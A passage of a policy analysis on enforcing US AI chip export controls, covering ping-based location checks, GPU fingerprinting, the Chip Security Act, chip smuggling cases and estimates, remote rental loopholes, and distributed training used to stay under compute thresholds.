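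A chip's owner can easily delay its replies, though. A company planning to move its chips could answer every ping 30 milliseconds late from the first day and blame its network. IAPS suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's reply time, but the company could keep reply times the same after moving the chips. The regulator can counter this by putting the burden of proof on the owner and treating each chip as suspect until it has replied fast enough to show that it is outside the restricted country.

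The company could also disconnect the chip from the internet so that it stops responding to location checks. The regulator would then know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip is. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or run on isolated networks. If 2% of a million monitored chips were unresponsive at any time, investigators would have to account for 20,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

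Even so, the 20,000 would be a better starting point than BIS has now. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Pings would let the bureau set aside chips that have very likely not been smuggled.

An attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can defeat the timing check. A cheap computer holding the key could sit in Singapore and answer in 5 milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. But every chip has a different key, so the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each one. The chip also has to work afterwards, because the attacker wants to use it somewhere else. Gu and colleagues expected that opening an AI chip would probably destroy it, which makes extraction unattractive to a company. A state laboratory might accept destroying many chips, or find a way to read the key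 without opening the package.

The cost also depends on which key signs the reply. If protected software on the server's CPU signs it, the $1,000 of equipment used in the TEE.fail attack may be enough to forge the signature. A location check should use the GPU's own key, which that attack did not extract.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a check that would still work after an attacker had extracted the key. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. In this method, the processing units on a GPU repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they do so varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint.

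A fixed fingerprint would be no better than a key, because an attacker could record and replay it. The landmark therefore sends the chip a number, called a seed, that determines which parts of the chip are used in each round and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before the chip goes on sale, the manufacturer would run the test with many secret seeds and store the fingerprints. The landmark later uses each seed only once, compares the chip's fingerprint with the stored one and times the reply.

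Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, which are closely related to the H100, with ten runs for each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They matched a single run correctly 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the right GPU every time.

The perfect score comes from a sample of only 24 chips, so the true accuracy could be lower. The 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, and at that rate each check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs per chip. They have not yet established whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after shipping, restarts, heating or years of use. If it changes, the check could mistake an honest owner's chip for a substitute.

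A bigger problem, at least for now, is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than 100 times the 26 milliseconds a signal needs to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. An attacker who made the run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the move. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention running the chip above its normal speed as one way to gain that time. Timing a separate, quicker ping wouldn't solve this, because a computer in Singapore with the stolen key could answer the ping while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from Shenzhen. The method as tested is therefore much better at showing which chip is answering than where it is.

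Registration could also be slow. One check a day for five years would use 1,825 seeds, and running each seed eight times would occupy every chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Registering enough seeds for weekly checks would take less than two hours per chip.

It is also unclear whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to answer for it. Tee and Happel think that finding out would take several rounds of attack and redesign, and suggest keeping many different tests in reserve so that an attacker who had broken one couldn't count on facing it again. This could work well against a company, which has to worry that a single wrong answer will expose it, but a state that didn't mind exposure could keep trying.

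### Comparing pings with inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the broadest comparison of location checks in October 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
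- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), methods that infer a chip's place from the networks it connects to, and pings

To pass, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. GPS can place a device to within 3 metres, but IAPS found that an attacker could fake the signal for as little as $200, and a real signal may not reach the inside of a data centre. Video is also insecure because the owner controls what the camera sees.

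Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. They compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method.

This is not surprising, because pings are so cheap. If an inspector's trip cost $10,000, it would have to cover 1,000 chips to match the $10 per chip implied by IAPS's estimate, and each chip would be checked only once. A result that holds in 10 million scenarios is unlikely to depend on one odd assumption about prices. But it concerns value for money in finding diverted chips, and doesn't show how well pings would work against a laboratory that can extract keys.

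CSET also sees "serious limitations" in pings. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. If so, pings can be judged secure only against a weaker attacker. Assuming a weaker attacker is reasonable for most smuggling rings, but a reader who sees only the word "secure" could think that pings are secure against a state too.

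Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He wants physical inspections as well, especially to follow up on suspicious results. An inspector can read serial numbers and question staff, so the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, a smuggler with a stolen key could answer every ping correctly but couldn't show an inspector the chip.

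### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

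The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. A company attestation is a declaration by the company, unlike remote attestation, in which chips send signed messages. Rehman points out that one option would be enough, and that the Commerce Department would choose which.

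The bill would not make any chip stop working. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, describes it as prohibiting kill switches, but the sentence it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a lock that depends on location). A chip maker could presumably still add one by choice. The exclusion partly addresses the fear that tracking would create backdoors, but it also means that a chip that fails its location check would keep running. IAPS had suggested that regulators might eventually disable or slow such chips. Without that option, the Act would rely on penalties and seizures, which would not deter an overt attacker.

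Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random. An owner who knows the date can prepare. Suppose a company keeps its chips in a restricted country for 50 weeks of the year and brings them back for the two weeks around an annual inspection. An inspector who comes on the expected date will always find the chips in place, while one who comes without warning in a random week has a 96% chance of finding them gone. A careless owner wouldn't exploit the warning, so the wording matters only if the audits are meant to catch deliberate evasion. The Commerce Department could fix the problem by making visits unannounced, which the word "periodic" doesn't forbid.

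Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, though the department could act sooner. Under the bill, techniques must be feasible "on such date of enactment", so the department might be unable to insist on fingerprinting, which still needs testing, even if it became reliable a year later.

In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to attach three China-focused export-control measures to the annual defence bill. By mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

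### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association's description of location checks as "potentially infeasible" contradicts what Nvidia's staff reportedly told Representative Foster in private. Foster's account is second-hand. Nvidia never put the statement in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that somebody can build such a system. Nvidia now requires overseas cloud companies to use this verification tool, which dates from 2025 and covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays.

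But the tool's existence shows little about who could deceive it. Nvidia describes it as a way for customers to verify their own products for BIS audits, and the customer is the party a regulator would suspect. The signed reports it relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, as Voltgrid News notes, so H100s can't provide them through this tool. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a cloud company that refuses. It will keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, which suggests it doesn't consider the software enough by itself.

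The industry association's phrase is easy to defend if the attacker is a state that can extract keys, but hard to defend if it is a negligent owner or an ordinary smuggler. Neither the phrase nor Foster's account specifies which attacker is assumed. The bill's purpose is reliable verification of illegal diversion, and people who divert chips illegally usually try to hide it, so a method that works only on careless owners shouldn't qualify. The table compares the bill's options and fingerprinting against these attackers. "Works" means that the regulator finds out about the diversion, since none of these methods stops the chip.

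| Method | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | Catches some mistakes | Fails if the company lies | Fails |
| Announced inspection | Works | Weak, because chips can return for the visit | Fails if the state stages the visit |
| Surprise inspection | Works | Works at the sites inspected | Fails if the state delays or bars inspectors |
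| Ping signed with the chip's key | Works | Works unless keys are cheap to extract | Fails once the state has the keys |
| Ping with a fingerprint | Works if fingerprints are stable | Unproven | Unproven |

If the Commerce Department accepted declarations, it could put the Act into effect almost immediately but would learn very little about smuggling. If it demanded pings that a state laboratory couldn't fake, the association would probably be right. Pings backed by surprise inspections seem feasible within the bill's deadline when the attacker is a company, at least for chips that can sign their replies.

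Tech Policy Press also objects that useful tracking would require "vast infrastructure" and reliable international cooperation. Following every chip in real time may require both, but a regulator doesn't have to do that. With weekly pings from a few dozen landmarks, it would learn within a week that a chip had left Singapore. Pings don't address Tech Policy Press's other objection, about barred customers who rent chips through intermediaries.

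## Smuggling, shell buyers and rented computing power

Renting through an intermediary is one of several ways to get restricted computing power without interfering with a chip. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists a dozen alleged smuggling cases, ranging from six chips to $2.5 billion of servers. All of them concern working chips that people bought and then diverted or resold. Nobody needed a laboratory, because the chips would run for anyone who plugged them in. In the cases recorded so far, the attacker is a commercial network of brokers, front companies and sometimes a manufacturer's own staff, and its main technique is lying about who the buyer is.

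### How the chips change hands

Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the company that will use its chips. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Each seller can check its own customer but may have to rely on that customer's word about the next buyer. Most AI chips sold abroad are made outside the United States, so American officials have few chances to intercept them.

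In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the largest prosecution for smuggling AI servers, against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the indictment, they had a front company in Southeast Asia order servers and sign false papers naming itself as the end user. The manufacturer shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to the front company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

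The front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme. Reports often give the $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, though it is the amount the company bought.

When the manufacturer's compliance team audited the servers in August 2025, it allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas. The network later prepared some of the same replicas for US Commerce Department inspectors, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 described an earlier version of the trick, in which smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

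The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two were still allegations at that point. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, is not a defendant, and prosecutors say the network deceived its compliance team, among others.

### Estimating what nobody caught

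The figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 (90% range: 211,000 to 1.09 million). Many of these chips are newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI also gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached these totals in two ways. The first starts with the alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes the detection rate is most likely about 25%, so each chip in a known case counts as four. At 10% each would count as ten, and at 80%, the top of the range in the main text (a note gives 60%), as 1.25. Nobody has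 measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each might handle in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total smuggled to about 146,000.

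| Starting point | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two kinds of smuggler. Shell companies buy small batches from resellers, while real cloud companies acting as fronts order in bulk and send on part of what they receive. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS, so the two figures support each other less than independent estimates would.

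The estimate from cases also relies heavily on two cases. The server case and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

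Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with exporters hiding the destination from Malaysian officials, though customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons.

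C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, has traced individual routes in public records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, its September report, describes three:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
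- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two add up to about $15 million, less than 1% of the purchases in the server case. They are good evidence that the routes exist, but C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents, so the total is a poor guide to how much passes through them.

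### What the manufacturer could see

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. If the indictment is right, servers worth $510 million had gone to China in the preceding weeks. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

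Huang testified that he probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, says in the article that the hearings pointed to at least "a massive compliance failure". Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

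Whatever Nvidia knew, its lack of evidence in May 2025 was a poor indicator of whether anyone was smuggling chips, because a network that can fill a warehouse with replicas can also pass an audit. A regulator who based a threat model on Nvidia's public statements would have assumed almost no attacker when smugglers were probably moving tens of thousands of chips.

### Routes that need no smuggling

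A barred company may be able to rent chips abroad instead of bringing them into China. According to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they loaded 80 terabytes of data to train a model that they planned to take home. Epoch AI's April 2026 report describes such rentals as generally permitted, provided the customer was not on a sanctions list or using the chips for a prohibited purpose.

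The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changed that by requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each server in the Malaysian case held eight H100s, the engineers' employer was renting about three times that many.

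The rule applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the customer, which includes who ultimately owns it. A customer can therefore evade a rental rule by hiding its parent company, just as a buyer can evade a sales rule by using a front company. A customer could also falsely claim the exemption for recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. A company might stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, if it can split the training among them.

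Subsidiaries are an older route. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* explains that this became unclear when the Commerce Department withdrew a broader rule in 2025, and remained so until the department issued guidance in May 2026. McGuire points out that the rules still don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, Aivres, is an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur and was reportedly a main supplier to Megaspeed.

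Megaspeed reportedly became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore company took ownership of it and a few weeks after the US government tightened the rules on buyers headquartered in China. At the end of that year, it had no customers and $5.7 million in cash. Because it was officially a Singaporean company, suppliers could still ship it billions of dollars of chips without a licence.

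Some chips can be exported to China with US government approval. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved exports of Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The exporter must confirm that no banned user will have access to the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese importer must check its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The H200 is an older model but still useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counted 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 as mainly using chips of its generation.

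Even if nobody could open any of these chips, extract a key or alter a circuit, the smuggled servers would still run in China and the rented ones in Malaysia. Tamper protection stops an owner from removing a control, so it is useful only if the chip has a control that the buyer wants to remove. A location check would be such a control for smuggled chips, but not for rented ones.

| Route | US rules in December 2026 | What could catch or stop it |
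|---|---|---|
| Smuggling with false papers | Illegal | Surprise inspections, location checks, informants |
| Front company with a hidden Chinese parent | Illegal without a licence | Checks on ownership |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Needs a licence, except inside the United States | Checks on ownership; closing the exception |
| Renting abroad | Needs a licence above about 760 H100s | Checks on customers |
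| Approved H200 purchase | Legal with a licence | Refusing the licence; checks on remote users |

Most entries in the last column are ordinary investigative work. CNAS recommended that exporters notify the government whenever controlled chips change hands, and that Congress pay whistleblowers. Rewards seem well suited to this attacker because the scheme needs brokers, shippers and people to relabel boxes, any of whom could report it. CNAS estimated that three smuggling deals described in press reports earned about $140 million in profit, compared with the Commerce Department's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million.

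### When the cheap route closes

So far, smugglers have answered each new obstacle with another deception. They responded to inspections by copying serial numbers and then by using replica servers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A technical attack would make sense only once the remaining deceptions cost more than the attack.

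Smuggling profits could pay for a laboratory attack. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which is a markup of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion on $2.5 billion of servers. It estimates that that case involved about 80,000 chips. The hypothetical laboratory attack used earlier, at $50 million to develop and $15,000 per chip, would cost $1.25 billion for that many chips, which is all of the lower markup or half of the higher one. A smuggling network would look for a software flaw first, because one that cost $100,000 to find would hardly affect the profit. If controls made smuggled chips scarcer, the markup would probably rise and more expensive attacks would become worthwhile.

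Closing off other routes would not necessarily lead to technical attacks, though. A Chinese company that can get an H200 licence or rent 700 H100s legally has less reason to pay someone to break a chip. Some buyers would turn to Chinese-made chips, and some smugglers would give up. Strict location checks with loose rental rules would probably lead to more renting, while strict rules on both would create the most demand for ways to defeat the checks.

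### What the record can predict

The smuggling cases include no laboratory attacks, but this is almost no evidence that smugglers would avoid them. Until recently the chips had no location check or expiring licence, so smugglers had nothing to attack. Investigators would also be less likely to notice a forged location report than a warehouse of replicas.

The smuggling record is better evidence of smugglers' money and willingness to take risks. In August 2025, a broker allegedly sent the manufacturer's co-founder a Justice Department announcement of arrests for chip smuggling. The co-founder replied with a string of sobbing-face emojis and kept working with the other two defendants, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2026). If the chance of being caught is 25%, a penalty has to exceed four times the expected gain to deter, or $5 billion for a markup of $1.25 billion. This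 estimate is rough, because Epoch AI's 25% is a share of chips, not the risk to any one scheme, and a prison sentence can't be expressed in dollars. But it suggests that a regulator shouldn't count on fear of discovery to keep commercial networks from attempting technical attacks.

Penalties also reach only part of the smuggling network. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so the final seller and the buyer there have little to hide from their own government. Most of the institutions in C4ADS's university cases have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A network that needed a state laboratory might therefore find one easily, though none of this shows that such a laboratory is working on AI chips.

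Officials can reassign inspectors and investigators within months as smugglers change their methods. New security circuits, however, may not be widespread until the early 2030s, so chip designers have to plan for the attackers of that time, who may no longer be able to evade controls through paperwork.

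## Training spread across many sites

A company can stay under the November 2026 threshold by renting from several data centres, but this helps only if those data centres can train one model together. Many other controls, such as reporting thresholds and power monitoring, are also based on the assumption that a large training run has to take place in one visible cluster. That assumption used to be safe, but new training methods are weakening it.

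*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. People often confuse the two, which use largely the same methods. A company evading a rule would normally use distributed training, but most public experiments are closer to decentralised training.

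### Why the chips had to be together

Developers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on a different share of the data. After every batch, the chips calculate how each copy's weights should change, then average these changes so that all the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this can happen several times a second, so data centres connect their servers with links of 400 gigabits per second or more.

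An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for the data that sites must exchange during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (weights), as an example. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

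### Synchronising rarely

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. It then calculates how much its weights have changed since the start of the round and sends that difference to the other sites. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the copy they started from, and begin another round. In the original experiments, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

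Sites spend less of their time waiting for data if they exchange updates less often. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes at 23 seconds per step. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. Sending it every 100 steps would take about 7% of the time, compared with 87% if the sites sent it after every step.

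The real run spent more than the calculated 7% of its time on exchanges. According to Epoch AI, each exchange took 7 minutes, or about 16% of the time, even though the sites had compressed each number to a single byte. The real connections were evidently much slower than the ideal one in the calculation.

Larger models are harder to train across many sites because they take longer to send. A model with a trillion parameters is 2 terabytes, which takes almost four and a half hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the sites still exchanged updates after every 38 minutes of training, they would be idle nearly 90% of the time.

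Compression can remove most of that delay. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts the exchange to 67 minutes. Sites can also send only the largest changes and save the rest to add to a later update. Training for Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, combined such methods to make updates 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality. If that worked on a trillion parameters, the exchange would take less than four minutes. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo avoids much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while the chips continue training.

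Memory also limits training across many sites, because each site normally has to hold the whole model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models sites of 16 H100s, which can hold about 91 billion parameters during training. A trillion-parameter model would need a group of 11 such sites, each holding some of its layers. These sites have to pass results to one another at every step, which brings back part of the problem of communication between sites. The start-up Pluralis has compressed this traffic by up to 100 times, but on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

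### The largest runs so far

INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train. As of May 2026, the largest published run of the DiLoCo type was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, after training on much less text. Data and training methods had improved since Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't show what was lost by spreading the training across sites.

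In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind leading models such as Grok 4. The computation used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because someone has to supply the chips. A network as large as Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and one with as much hardware as Bitcoin could perform 3 × 10^27.

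The loss of efficiency grows with the number of sites, because the copies drift apart and their average is worse than a single well-trained copy. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI extends this to a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. Rahman's simulator gives a larger loss, more than sixfold at 625 sites, where Epoch AI's rule gives about 3.5-fold. Both figures extrapolate a long way. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters.

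The later stages of training may be easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which sites can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. Someone who starts from a published model can therefore skip the stage that needs the most communication.

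These projects are good evidence that training over the internet works, but because all of them were public, they show little about whether anyone could do it secretly.

### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

Governments use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for models above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets transparency rules above 10^26. Splitting a run across sites doesn't change the total, so the rules would normally still apply, but anyone who sees only one site's share may not realise that.

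Researchers call spreading training across many sites "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a report. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an openly published language model. Training BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which the developer could divide into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

The developer could run those jobs one after another, each starting from the weights that the previous one saved. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the simplest and cheapest method. It requires different accounts or cloud providers but not DiLoCo, and it loses almost no efficiency because each job runs at full speed in a proper cluster. Running the jobs at the same time is faster but needs low-communication training. The developer could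 also disguise each job, for example as a weather simulation.

A developer that owns its chips can divide the hardware as well. MIRI researchers have proposed an international agreement that would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be registered and ban training above 10^24 operations. The agreement counts networked machines as one cluster, so it already forbids spreading them out. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

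### What the evader gives up

Rahman estimates the cheapest way to pass several thresholds using only sites of that size, connected at 100 megabits per second. The last column, derived from Rahman's efficiency figures, compares the operations the chips perform with those a well-planned run in one cluster would need for an equally good model.

| Size of run | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Operations performed per useful operation |
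|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed international limit) | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 4.3 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 20 |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | About 75,000 H100s | $3.8 billion | 12 |

At 10^24 operations the penalty is small. At 10^26 the evader gets a model only about as good as one that a single cluster could train with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly the amount Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Part of this penalty arises because small sites can hold only small models, which the evader must train on far more data than is efficient. Rahman thinks the measure overstates the penalty when the excess data is modest, since companies often choose smaller models to save on running costs.

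The evader also loses time. The costs in the table assume a run of about two years, which makes sense only if an agreement has slowed AI progress nearly everywhere. At recent rates of progress, Rahman's formula limits a run to four and a half months, because a run started later with newer chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Finishing the 10^25 run in that time would take more than five times as many chips, so the hardware would cost at least $160 million. Rahman says that six-month runs would still pass the thresholds by wide margins, but this can't be true of the cheapest configurations, which only just reach them in two years.

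A training run is harder to keep secret when it is spread across more sites, even though each site is harder to notice. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out on a power grid or in a satellite image. But somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of being exposed by an employee, a supplier or an inspector. Over two years, the chance that at least one site is exposed is about 4% with two sites, 50% with 34, and almost 100% with 625. Exposing one site might not stop the run, since newer versions of DiLoCo can continue without it, but it would give investigators a lead.

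### What cloud providers could see together

Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could detect most splitting if they pooled their records. They assume fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs. Each provider would check its customers' identities and measure every large job's total operations, speed and network traffic, without looking at code or data. It would report suspicious jobs to a central body under a customer identifier.

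That body would add up a customer's jobs across providers. If the jobs ran in sequence, the body could tell from their combined total that they might be one training run. If they ran in parallel, it would also check whether they were exchanging data. Disguising the work doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. The aim is to force an evader to spend three years or more on a run, by which time the model would be out of date.

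The scheme still depends on the first filter flagging the separate jobs that make up a split training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs above 10^24. Each of the 10^22 jobs RAND describes is a hundredth of that size, so the filter would have to detect it by its speed or the links between its servers. Even a site of 16 H100s running for two years could perform only about 8 × 10^23 operations, which is below the 10^24 cutoff.

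Seferis and Fist expect data exchange to remain conspicuous even if developers reduce it a thousandfold. Rahman considers traffic monitoring nearly useless because a site in the 10^25 run would need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home connection. They are describing different observers. A cloud provider should notice 40 megabits per second, or about 430 gigabytes a day, coming from a training job with no reason to contact the outside world. To an internet company, the same traffic would look like one busy customer among millions, and the evader could vary its timing or route it through other machines. Pooled records are therefore promising against a developer that rents from large clouds but do little against one that owns its chips and keeps them in small buildings.

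As of June 2026, even the promising half was not in place, because American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government (CNAS 2026).

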